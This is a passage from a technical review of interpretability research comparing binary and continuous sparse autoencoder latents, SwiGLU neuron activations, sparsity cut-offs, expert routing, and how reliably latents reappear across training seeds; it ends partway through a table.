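Binary transcoders reconstructed less accurately than continuous ones, and replacing part of the language model with a binary transcoder worsened the model's predictions more. But the binary transcoders' latents were easier to interpret on average. Quirke and colleagues tested explanations of the latents with two methods introduced by Paulo and colleagues. In detection, a language model uses the explanation to predict whether a text activates the latent. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the latent fires on highlighted tokens. On SmolLM2-135M, binary transcoders matched or beat continuous ones on fuzzing at every layer and every k tested.

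Weighting each latent's score by its firing frequency removed the binary transcoders' advantage, and they often did worse than continuous ones. In one layer, the most frequent binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous latent fired on more than 10%. Binary latents that fired very often tended to have low scores.

The larger model gave a different result. These are F1 scores from a single training run, averaged over four layers:

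| Test | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Binary transcoders scored higher than continuous ones on every measure, but the absolute scores are less impressive than they look. Each test used 50 examples where the feature fired and 50 where it didn't, so a judge that always answered "active" would get an F1 of 0.667. The continuous transcoders' detection scores are barely above that.

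High scores can also hide missed cases. One binary latent with perfect scores had the explanation "the verb 'search' or its variants", but it fired on only some of the instances in the texts where it was active. The test did not detect this because its inactive examples were random texts, which rarely mention searching.

Binary transcoders surprisingly outscored continuous ones at sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier that reads only a few latents can recognise a concept. Averaged over four layers of SmolLM2-135M, binary transcoders scored 69.0, continuous transcoders 67.3, and the Gumbel variant 70.7. Quirke and colleagues write that binary transcoders did worse before fine-tuning, but in their published scores the binary version is ahead in three of the four layers. It was still ahead, at 69.5 against 67.6, after the transcoders were fine-tuned to preserve the model's predictions.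 One possible reason is that a classifier often has to detect only whether a concept is present.

### Whether ambiguity moved into dense latents

Quirke and colleagues suggest that information normally stored in weak firings had moved into very frequent, uninterpretable latents. If so, some ambiguity may be impossible to remove, because suppressing it in one place makes it reappear in another. They suspect this but say they cannot prove it. They add that it would make fully decomposing a network into interpretable features a misguided goal.

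The information that moved may have been well defined. Suppose the layer's output vector is 20% longer on some tokens than on others. A continuous transcoder can raise all its active latents by 20%, so no single latent has to represent the length. A binary transcoder cannot do this, so it might learn a latent that fires whenever the output vector is long. Such a latent could fire on a large share of tokens and seem meaningless to someone reading the texts, even though it tracks the vector's length.

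TopK could also encourage dense latents. On a token where only 20 latents are useful and k is 32, a continuous transcoder can give the other 12 tiny activations. A binary one adds a full-length vector for every selected latent with a positive pre-activation. It can avoid this by making the unwanted pre-activations negative, but if it doesn't learn to do so, the least harmful extra latent may be one with a short vector that suits almost any token. Dead latents, which were numerous in some runs, would make the remaining latents fire more often. The firing frequencies add up to at most k, so if half the latents die and the total stays the same, the average frequency of the rest doubles.

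The weighted scores also have a statistical problem. Quirke and colleagues scored 100 latents per layer. If 99 of them each fire on 0.1% of tokens and one fires on half, that one latent carries 83% of the weight. The weighted average then depends heavily on the scores of very few latents, and on which dense latents were sampled.

Scores for individual latents are unreliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently a test scored the same latents when one part of the procedure changed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When only the wording of the explanations changed, agreement was about 0.25 for fuzzing in both models studied, but 0.82 and 0.93 for detection. Average scores over many latents were much more stable. The unweighted advantage of binary transcoders is therefore fairly credible, while the weighted results are weak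 evidence that ambiguity moved and, on the larger model, weak evidence that it did not.

A more direct test would compare the two kinds of transcoder token by token. If the idea is right, the weak firings of continuous latents should predict when the dense binary latents fire. Training a binary transcoder without a fixed k would show whether TopK is partly responsible.

### A binary autoencoder without TopK

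Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, built a binary autoencoder that has no TopK step, and they report no dense latents. A latent is 1 whenever its pre-activation is at least zero, so the number of active latents can vary freely between inputs. Two penalties, computed over batches of 512 inputs, keep activity low. One adds up the absolute covariances between different latents. The other is an entropy term,

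−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is latent i's firing frequency in the batch.

The entropy term alone does not explain the lack of dense latents. A latent's contribution rises until its frequency reaches about 37%, then falls to zero for a latent that is always on. If 1,000 latents each fire on 1% of tokens, their contributions total 66. If ten fire on half of all tokens and the other 990 on about 0.5%, L0 is still 10 but the total falls to 43. At a fixed L0, the entropy term therefore favours dense latents, whereas the quadratic-frequency penalty discourages them.

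The covariance penalty is a more likely cause of the absence of dense latents. Two latents that each fire on half of all tokens can have a covariance as large as 0.25, compared with at most 0.001 for two that each fire on 0.1%. So the penalty falls mainly on dense latents that overlap with others. As in Gemma Scope 2, the absence of dense latents may reflect the penalty rather than the language model.

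Cho and colleagues used burstiness in place of strength to select examples and count active latents. Burstiness is log₂|b − p|, where b is the latent's value (0 or 1) on a given input and p is its probability of firing. For a latent with p = 0.001, burstiness is about 0 when it fires and −10 when it does not. For a latent with p = 0.9, it is −3.3 when it fires and −0.15 when it does not, so the latent counts as more active when it is off. Burstiness measures how unusual a latent's state is and does not recover the missing strength.

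On Llama 3.2-1B and 3B, the binary autoencoder had more active latents than any alternative in four of the five layers tested, but its average interpretability score was below TopK's in all five. In layer 11 of the 1B model, it had 5,464 active latents with an average score of 0.36, compared with 3,417 and 0.44 for TopK. Cho and colleagues think the binary autoencoder finds complex features that are hard to put into words. They note that it has the best average once some low-scoring latents are removed, but removing low scorers would raise any autoencoder's average.

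Their most useful evidence about strength comes from an experiment that partly restores it. They combined several binary values into one graded activation before decoding, so that two bits give the levels 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The number of decoder vectors stayed the same. In layer 11 the results were:

| Bits per activation | Possible levels | Reconstruction loss | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0110 | 5,464 |
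| 2 | 4 | 0.0077 | 4,195 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0070 | 3,023 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0066 | 2,841 |

The second bit reduced the loss by 30%, and the next two together reduced it by only another 10% of its original value. Some strength information clearly helps reconstruction, but a few levels provide most of the benefit. The fall in active latents also fits Cho and colleagues' suggestion that a binary autoencoder splits a continuous attribute, such as colour, into several on-off latents. A count of binary latents may therefore overstate the number of distinct features.

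### Binarising a model's own units

Reconstruction loss does not show whether the language model uses differences in strength. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tested this in OpenAI models they had trained on Python code with most weights fixed at zero. Because each unit in these models has few connections, they could isolate the small circuit that performs a simple task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

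They then replaced every unit in a circuit with a step function and measured how much worse the circuit performed. Each unit could take two values, neither of which had to be zero. To choose starting values, they tried splitting the unit's range at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up, used the average activation on each side as the two values, and kept the split that harmed performance least. During training, a smooth function gradually sharpened into the step.

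Models could still perform many tasks after this change, though the results were noisy. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights tended to lose less performance. So did models of the same size with more nonzero weights, even though their circuits were larger. The units in a small circuit are therefore not necessarily just on or off.

Some units need more than two values. In a task that requires closing a list with one bracket or two, one unit has three meaningful levels: outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. An on-off description would merge two of them. The activations of other units increase steadily through the text, which helps the model attend more to recent tokens.

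The bracket circuit also shows that strength can cause behaviour. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head compares the result with a threshold. If the signal is 1 on each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets in 20 tokens give 0.10 and one gives 0.05. Two brackets in 80 tokens give 0.025, so a long nested list can produce a lower average than a short flat one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues predicted from this that the model would close only one bracket on long nested lists, and it did. The errors followed the unit's strength closely, and long nested lists caused the same error in similarly capable models with ordinary dense weights.

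Quirke and colleagues propose combining binary and continuous latents in one autoencoder, perhaps with the mix learned from the data. The bracket unit is a reason to also allow latents with a few fixed levels, as in Cho and colleagues' two-bit version.

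## Neurons that are almost never exactly zero

An autoencoder's ReLU, threshold or TopK rule sets inactive latents to exactly zero. Neurons in many older language models could also be exactly zero. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis studied the OPT models, which use ReLUs, and considered only whether each neuron was active. They found many neurons in the early layers that never fired on a large and varied collection of text. Inactive neurons can't be counted this way in most current models, because nearly every neuron has a nonzero activation on every token.

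### A neuron that multiplies two numbers

Most recent models use gated MLP layers. The most common kind is SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) lists as a component of Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. A SwiGLU neuron has two sets of input weights, and from an incoming vector x it computes a gate value g and an up-projection u:

g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

activation = Swish(g) · u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

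The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed output vector, w_out, to the model's representation of the token.

Swish is a smooth version of the ReLU. It is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. In between it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28 near g = −1.3. Since u can have either sign, there are four cases:

| Gate g | Up-projection u | Activation |
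|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

A negative gate value (a closed gate) makes the activation small but not zero. The activation is exactly zero only if g or u is exactly zero, which practically never happens.

Ge (2026), in *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*, compared SwiGLU and squared-ReLU neurons within the same mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Each expert had a SwiGLU branch and a branch of neurons that square the output of a ReLU. In the largest model, 85.75% of the squared-ReLU activations were exactly zero, compared with 0.00% of the SwiGLU activations after rounding. Both branches received the same inputs, so the difference comes from the activation function rather than the text. Zeros need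 not make a model worse. In two smaller models, experts made only of squared-ReLU neurons had about 2% lower perplexity (the exponential of the prediction loss) than SwiGLU experts of the same size.

The sign of a SwiGLU activation has no meaning on its own. Reversing the signs of both w_up and w_out reverses the sign of every activation but leaves the model's output unchanged. To interpret the sign, an analyst has to know which way the output vector points.

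Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, examine a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B. Its output vector closely matches the direction that makes "again" the next token, so a positive activation promotes "again" and a negative one suppresses it. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens and counted the four sign combinations separately. On 67.7% of tokens, the gate value g was positive and u was negative, which gives a negative activation. The strongest of these usually came before other adverbs, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". On 17.34%, g and u were both negative, which gives a positive activation. The strongest of these came where "again" was the right or a plausible next word, as after "once". They found no obvious pattern in the two combinations with a positive u.

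The combination that best explains this neuron therefore has a closed gate, so the activation is at most 0.28 times the size of u. As Gerstner and Schütze point out, a tool that listed only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed it.

### Three ways to choose a cut-off

A SwiGLU neuron has a firing frequency only after someone decides how large an activation must be to count as firing. Suppose the magnitude of a neuron's activation follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Then the cut-off determines all the statistics of the two-part model except σ, which is always 1:

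| Cut-off | Firing frequency | Mean strength | σ/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 5 | 0.20 |

At a cut-off of 4, this neuron has the same σ/μ as unit A from the first section, which really was off on most tokens. A small change in the cut-off distinguishes them, as with JumpReLU thresholds. Raising the cut-off by 0.1 removes about 10% of this neuron's firings but almost none of unit A's.

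The simplest cut-off is one fixed value for all neurons, but activations differ in scale between layers. *Dynamic Activation Pitfalls in LLaMA Models*, a 2024 study, lists the cut-offs that produce various relative errors in a layer's output in LLaMA-2-7B. A cut-off of about 0.003 gives an error of 20% in the first layer but only 1% in the eleventh. The share of neurons counted as inactive, averaged over the model, also rises steeply with the tolerated error, from 14.7% at an error of 1% to 67% at 20% and 92% at 50%.

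As with latents, neurons within a layer can also differ in scale, because a shorter output vector can offset larger activations. A neuron with larger activations would then have a higher frequency at a fixed cut-off, even if its effect on the layer's output were the same. Multiplying each activation by the length of w_out before applying the cut-off would remove this problem.

A percentile cut-off adjusts to each neuron's scale, but it also fixes how often the neuron fires. If neurons count as firing above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd, every neuron fires on 6% of tokens. The frequency then gives no information about an individual neuron, though the activation values at those percentiles still do.

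Researchers can instead set the cut-off at a fraction of the neuron's strongest activation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata discusses both options and argues against standardising all neurons, preferring to trust each one's own range. But the strongest activation depends on the sample. For the exponential neuron above, the maximum would typically be about 14 in a million tokens and 24 in ten billion, so a cut-off at a quarter of the maximum would give a frequency of 2.7% in the smaller sample and 0.27% in the larger one.

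The remaining option is to keep the smallest set of activations that preserves the model's output. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) ranked the activations in a layer by magnitude and kept the largest until they made up a chosen fraction of the layer's total magnitude. For a fraction of 90%, two activations are enough if the values are 6, −3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but all five are needed if they are 2.2, 2.1, −2, 1.9 and 1.8. They lowered the fraction until the model retained 99% of its original performance, and called the share of activations set to zero at that point the critical sparsity. *Sparsing Law* (2024) had earlier used a similar measure, based on the cut-off at which perplexity rose by 1%.

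This choice makes the cut-off meaningful, since an activation below it makes little difference to what the model does. It has two drawbacks. First, a neuron's firing frequency now depends on the other neurons, as in TopK, and on the test used to measure performance. For one language model, critical sparsity was 33 percentage points higher on a test of physical common sense than on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Second, ranking by magnitude only approximates the smallest set, because a small activation may have an important effect, so the true number of neurons needed could be lower than any of these methods finds.

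### Goodfire's measurements

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. For each token in each layer, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

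That is a small increase for removing so many activations, but it would exceed the 1% limit on the rise in perplexity used in *Sparsing Law*. If the original loss were 2, a 2.9% increase would add 0.058 to the loss and raise perplexity by about 6%.

Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd. These percentiles are calculated for one neuron across many tokens, whereas the 92.2% figure ranks many neurons on one token. The first describes lifetime sparseness and the second describes population sparseness, and neither implies the other.

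A neuron's influence should be somewhat concentrated at extreme activations, because its output is proportional to its activation. If influence grew with the square of the activation, the most extreme 6% of tokens would account for 32% of a neuron's influence under a Gaussian distribution and 47% under a two-sided exponential. A share above half therefore suggests that the tails are at least a little heavier than exponential, or that influence grows faster than the square of the activation.

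Stronger firings were also easier to describe, as with autoencoder latents. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts. This test is easy, since a description that is much too broad would still pass. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

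These results support describing a neuron mainly by its extreme activations, but they do not imply that the rest are noise. Removing all of them together increases the loss by 2.9%, and the OLMo neuron shows that a weak activation can have a clear meaning.

### The same measurement in 23 models

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement later in November 2026 on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. Goodfire had fixed the number of neurons and measured the loss. The replication instead fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and searched for the number of neurons needed.

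In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Szatkowski and colleagues had already found a similar trend in Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen models when they measured task accuracy instead of loss, so the result does not depend on one measure.

The number of neurons needed per token rose in every dense family:

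| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons active at this cut-off is the mean firing frequency, and the number active per token is L0. The smallest Gemma 3 model has about 37,000 neurons and the largest about 1.33 million, so L0 can rise twentyfold while the average neuron fires little more than half as often. A description of one neuron then has fewer firings to cover, but a full explanation of one prediction has to account for more neurons.

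Part of the rise in L0 may come from setting the limit as a percentage of each model's loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% limit allows them a smaller absolute increase. A model with a loss of 3 is allowed an increase of 0.087, while one with a loss of 2 is allowed only 0.058. Using the same absolute limit for every model would show how much of the rise this explains.

Explaining one behaviour can take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's choice between singular and plural verbs, and that neurons were as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents. A large L0 therefore makes a complete account of a token's processing very long, but particular behaviours can still have short explanations.

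### What the experts' inputs contribute

The replication also showed that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% is too low for the share of neurons kept in the whole model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert in each layer that is active on every token, and Goodfire kept all of its neurons without counting them in that figure. With them included, the rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. The two percentages imply that the shared expert has about 500 neurons, so the rule keeps about 820 per layer. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared expert's neurons together with the others, keeping 12%, or roughly 550 per layer, was enough to stay within the same rise in loss.

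Routing also complicates firing frequency by reintroducing exact zeros. When the router does not select an expert for a token, that expert's neurons contribute nothing to that token. In a related model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router selects 8 of 128 experts for each token, so an average expert receives 6.25% of tokens. A neuron in such an expert that exceeds its cut-off on 8% of the tokens the expert receives would fire on 0.5% of all tokens. Papers on these models need to state whether they report frequency over all tokens or over the tokens the expert receives.

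The router can also make a neuron look more selective than its weights alone would. Suppose a neuron responds to any capitalised word, but the router sends its expert mostly the names of months. Most of the neuron's strongest activations will then be on months, even though it would respond just as strongly to "Madrid" as to "March".

To test for this, inneratom-ai measured selectivity by how few distinct tokens produced a neuron's strongest activations. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai then grouped the same tokens using k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar vectors, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective with these groups, which suggests much of their selectivity comes from sorting the tokens beforehand.

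The description "month detector" would still predict the example neuron's behaviour inside the model, where "Madrid" rarely reaches it, but would be misleading in a comparison with a dense model, whose neurons receive every token. It is unclear how far the result applies to Goodfire's model, because inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on it and its choice of expert depends much less on which token the router receives.

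### Negative activations and unrelated concepts

Most of these measurements start from the texts that activate a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, also looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is the same in both, though someone reading only the prompts might conclude that it has two unrelated functions.

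This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so when it acts strongly it subtracts its output vector. Its positive activations all occur with a closed gate, which limits their size. A list of its highest activations would contain only these weaker cases, not the ones that produce "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence that a typical firing does not mix unrelated meanings. But the figure is for single firings, so it would not include a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. In *Part 2* of the study, they describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because its vector is fixed and the context determines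 how much of it is added and with which sign.

Cammarata treats each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He notes that these shares depend on the cut-off for weak activations, which tend to add related subjects. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

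Separate frequencies and strengths for the two poles would describe the "John" neuron well, because all its strong activations have the same sign. They would not be enough for the "again" neuron in OLMo. Its positive pole combines activations with an open gate, which have no obvious pattern, and activations with a closed gate, which predict "again". Separating the two groups requires recording the sign of the gate as well as the activation.

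## Matching features across autoencoders of different seeds, sizes and training data

Each autoencoder training run produces its own set of latents in its own order, so anyone who has described a latent in one autoencoder has to search for it in another. Neurons in a given model don't need this search, because neuron 500 in a layer is the same neuron for everyone who studies it. Matching latents requires a measure of how similar two latents are and a rule for pairing them. Some similarity measures depend heavily on how often the latents fire.

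### Directions, activations and firing events

The quickest measure is the cosine similarity of two latents' decoder directions, which requires only the autoencoders' weights. It compares what the latents add to a reconstruction. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that it does not test whether the latents are active on the same tokens.

To test that, a researcher runs both autoencoders on the same text and correlates the two latents' activations, h and k. For rare latents, subtracting the means makes little difference, so the correlation is close to

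E[hk] / √(E[h²] E[k²])

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. The average has to include tokens on which only one latent fires. *SharedSAE* (2026), which compares latents across language models, keeps these tokens because leaving them out would hide real disagreements.

Other measures ignore strength and compare only the firing events. If the latents fire on shares p₁ and p₂ of tokens, and both fire on a share p₁₂, then

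Jaccard = p₁₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁₂)

F1 = 2p₁₂ / (p₁ + p₂)

The Jaccard index J of two latents is the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is active. F1 equals 2J/(1 + J), so the two measures rank pairs of latents in the same order.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that direction similarity can be 1 while activation similarity is 0, or the reverse, even if both autoencoders reconstruct perfectly. For example, one run's latent for dates in news articles and another run's latent for dates in history books could have the same direction but never fire together. They also consider causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when each latent is removed. If the output depends linearly on the activations, causal similarity is the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine similarity of the two directions' effects on the output,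 so latents that never fire together have a causal similarity of 0 even if their directions are the same.

Two autoencoders that start from the same random weights could have similar decoder directions without having learned the same features. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) followed an autoencoder with 2,048 latents through training on Pythia-160M. After one-to-one matching, the similarity between the autoencoder's random starting decoder directions and its final ones was 0.895.

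### How frequency limits the overlap

Two latents can fire together at most as often as the rarer one fires. Suppose a latent for dogs fires on 1% of tokens, and a latent for poodles fires on 0.1%, always together with the first. The Jaccard index is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, and F1 is 0.002/0.011 ≈ 0.18. For two on-off variables nested like this, the correlation is

√[p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))]

where p₁ is the lower frequency. This gives 0.31. No arrangement of the firings could produce higher scores at these frequencies:

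| Frequency of the rarer latent (the other fires on 1%) | Highest on-off correlation | Highest F1 | Highest Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.2% | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A low score can therefore mean that two latents respond to the same thing, but one responds more broadly. To check, a researcher can compute the share of the rarer latent's firings that coincide with the other's. That share is 100% for the poodle latent and would be about 1% for an unrelated latent.

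Different thresholds can have the same effect as different breadth. Suppose two JumpReLU latents have the same direction and pre-activation. The pre-activation is positive on 1% of tokens, where it is exponentially distributed with mean 1. One latent has a threshold of 0 and the other a threshold of 2.3, so the second fires on only 0.1% of tokens. Their F1 is again 0.18 and their on-off correlation 0.31. But the correlation of their activations is 0.77, because the strongest tenth of the first latent's firings accounts for about 60% of its total squared activation.

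Suvorikova and colleagues derive the general rule in terms of what they call a latent's energy, its mean squared activation E[h²] = p(μ² + σ²), which determines its contribution to reconstruction. If several latents in another autoencoder divide one latent's firings between them and keep the same strengths, the activation similarity with each is the square root of its share of the energy. In this example the share is 0.60, so the similarity is √0.60 ≈ 0.77. With constant strengths, the share of energy equals the share of firings, and the similarity is √0.1 ≈ 0.32, almost equal to the on-off limit. Activation correlation is therefore higher than F1 when the shared firings are the strong ones and lower when they are the weak ones.

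### Rules for pairing latents

After computing similarities, a researcher still has to decide which latents to pair. The choice can matter a lot, as an invented example with two latents from each of two runs shows:

| | Second run, latent X | Second run, latent Y |
|---|---|---|
| First run, latent 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| First run, latent 2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

With a similarity of at least 0.7 required for a match, five common rules give three different answers:

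| Rule | First-run latents matched |
|---|---|
| Nearest match: each latent takes its most similar counterpart, even if another latent has taken it | 2 of 2 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours: each latent must be the other's most similar counterpart | 1 of 2 |
| Greedy one-to-one: pair the most similar latents first, then the most similar of the rest | 1 of 2 |
| Optimal one-to-one: choose the pairing with the highest total similarity | 2 of 2 |
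| Exclusive: neither latent may have another counterpart above 0.7 | 0 of 2 |

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) matches features mainly by mutual nearest neighbours because this rule is conservative. Studies of different seeds more often use optimal one-to-one matching, which the Hungarian algorithm computes efficiently.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which SynthSAEBench uses to compare latents with known features, works equally well for two trained autoencoders. With n matched pairs of directions dᵢ and d′ⱼ,

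MCC = (1/n) · max Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)|

where the maximum is over all one-to-one matchings. In the example it is (0.80 + 0.85)/2 ≈ 0.83. The absolute value means that two exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match. That makes little sense for the antipodal pairs common among dense latents, since the two members of such a pair fire on different tokens.

### Training again from a different seed

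Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both autoencoders saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

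Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these latents had good explanations. One that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had an explanation score of 0.865 but a similarity of only 0.10 to its closest match in another run. A single autoencoder therefore misses features that a reader would consider meaningful.

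More latents or a higher k reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. The latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine runs and the rarest tended to be unshared, but many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much higher consistency is possible. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M and reached an MCC of about 0.80 between runs with TopK. They chose the training settings that gave the highest MCC, so this is closer to a best case than a typical one. It is also hard to compare with the 42% of latents that Paulo and Belrose found were shared, because MCC is an average. An MCC of 0.80 could come from 65% of latents with a similarity of 0.97 and 35% with 0.48, and then only 65% would count as shared.

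Their results show a much clearer link with frequency:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Mean similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

A likely reason is that the rarest group would fire only about 50 to 1,200 times in 500 million training tokens. Song and colleagues emphasise another reason, that autoencoders give common features more than their share of latents. They simulated ten groups of 80 features, with Zipfian group frequencies, and trained autoencoders with 80 latents. The number of latents per group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common group gets about 38 latents for its 80 features and the rarest gets one or two. Which rare features those latents represent may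 then depend on the seed.

Having too many latents also reduced consistency. With 160 latents for 80 equally common features, the autoencoders recovered the true directions well (MCC 0.95), but the MCC between runs was only 0.77. Several latents matched the same feature well, and different runs ended up with different ones.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead. They compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. For BatchTopK autoencoders, the share of matched latents rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction at these smaller amounts was close to that of the reference, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder's latents are reproducible.

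Without the 0.7 threshold, the encoder and decoder matchings picked the same counterpart for 67% of latents even at 5 million tokens. Shared initial weights may explain much of this agreement. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. One of these pairs has a similarity below 0.2, and its latents have different explanations, the word "average" in one run and mathematical formatting in the other. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about the Gemma Scope autoencoders. Google DeepMind told them that all of these had started from the same seed, which may have inflated the matches another team found between layers.

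### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

In the largest seed experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how reliably each latent reappears. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

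Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable, and that the average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. The 75% figure is far above 42%, but they used half as many latents, a different model and part of the network, and a matching rule that ignores encoder directions. They also used nearest matches rather than one-to-one matching, but this made almost no difference.

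Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Stable latents were also more likely to have a high mean strength. To compare their contributions, Gerasimov and colleagues zeroed random groups of stable latents and, separately, groups of unstable latents four times as large. At the average frequencies, zeroing the unstable group removes about 1.6 times as many firings, yet it harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Counting latents therefore overstates how much two autoencoders differ in what they reconstruct.

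The directions of the unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and these dimensions were largely the same across seeds, so the unstable latents were not random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often choose different directions within the same subspace. For example, three latents at 0°, 120° and 240° in a plane can represent any point in it with non-negative activations. Another run could do the same with latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. The highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.5, so no latent would match, although both sets span the same plane.

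In a simulation testing this idea, 80 features had unrestricted directions and 20 were confined to a plane. The unrestricted features reappeared in nearly every run, but the confined ones reappeared in only about a quarter. This shows that the mechanism can cause instability, but not that it causes most of the instability in language models. In GPT-2, more training data did not eliminate the unstable latents, and their share levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

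The design of the autoencoder made a large difference:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
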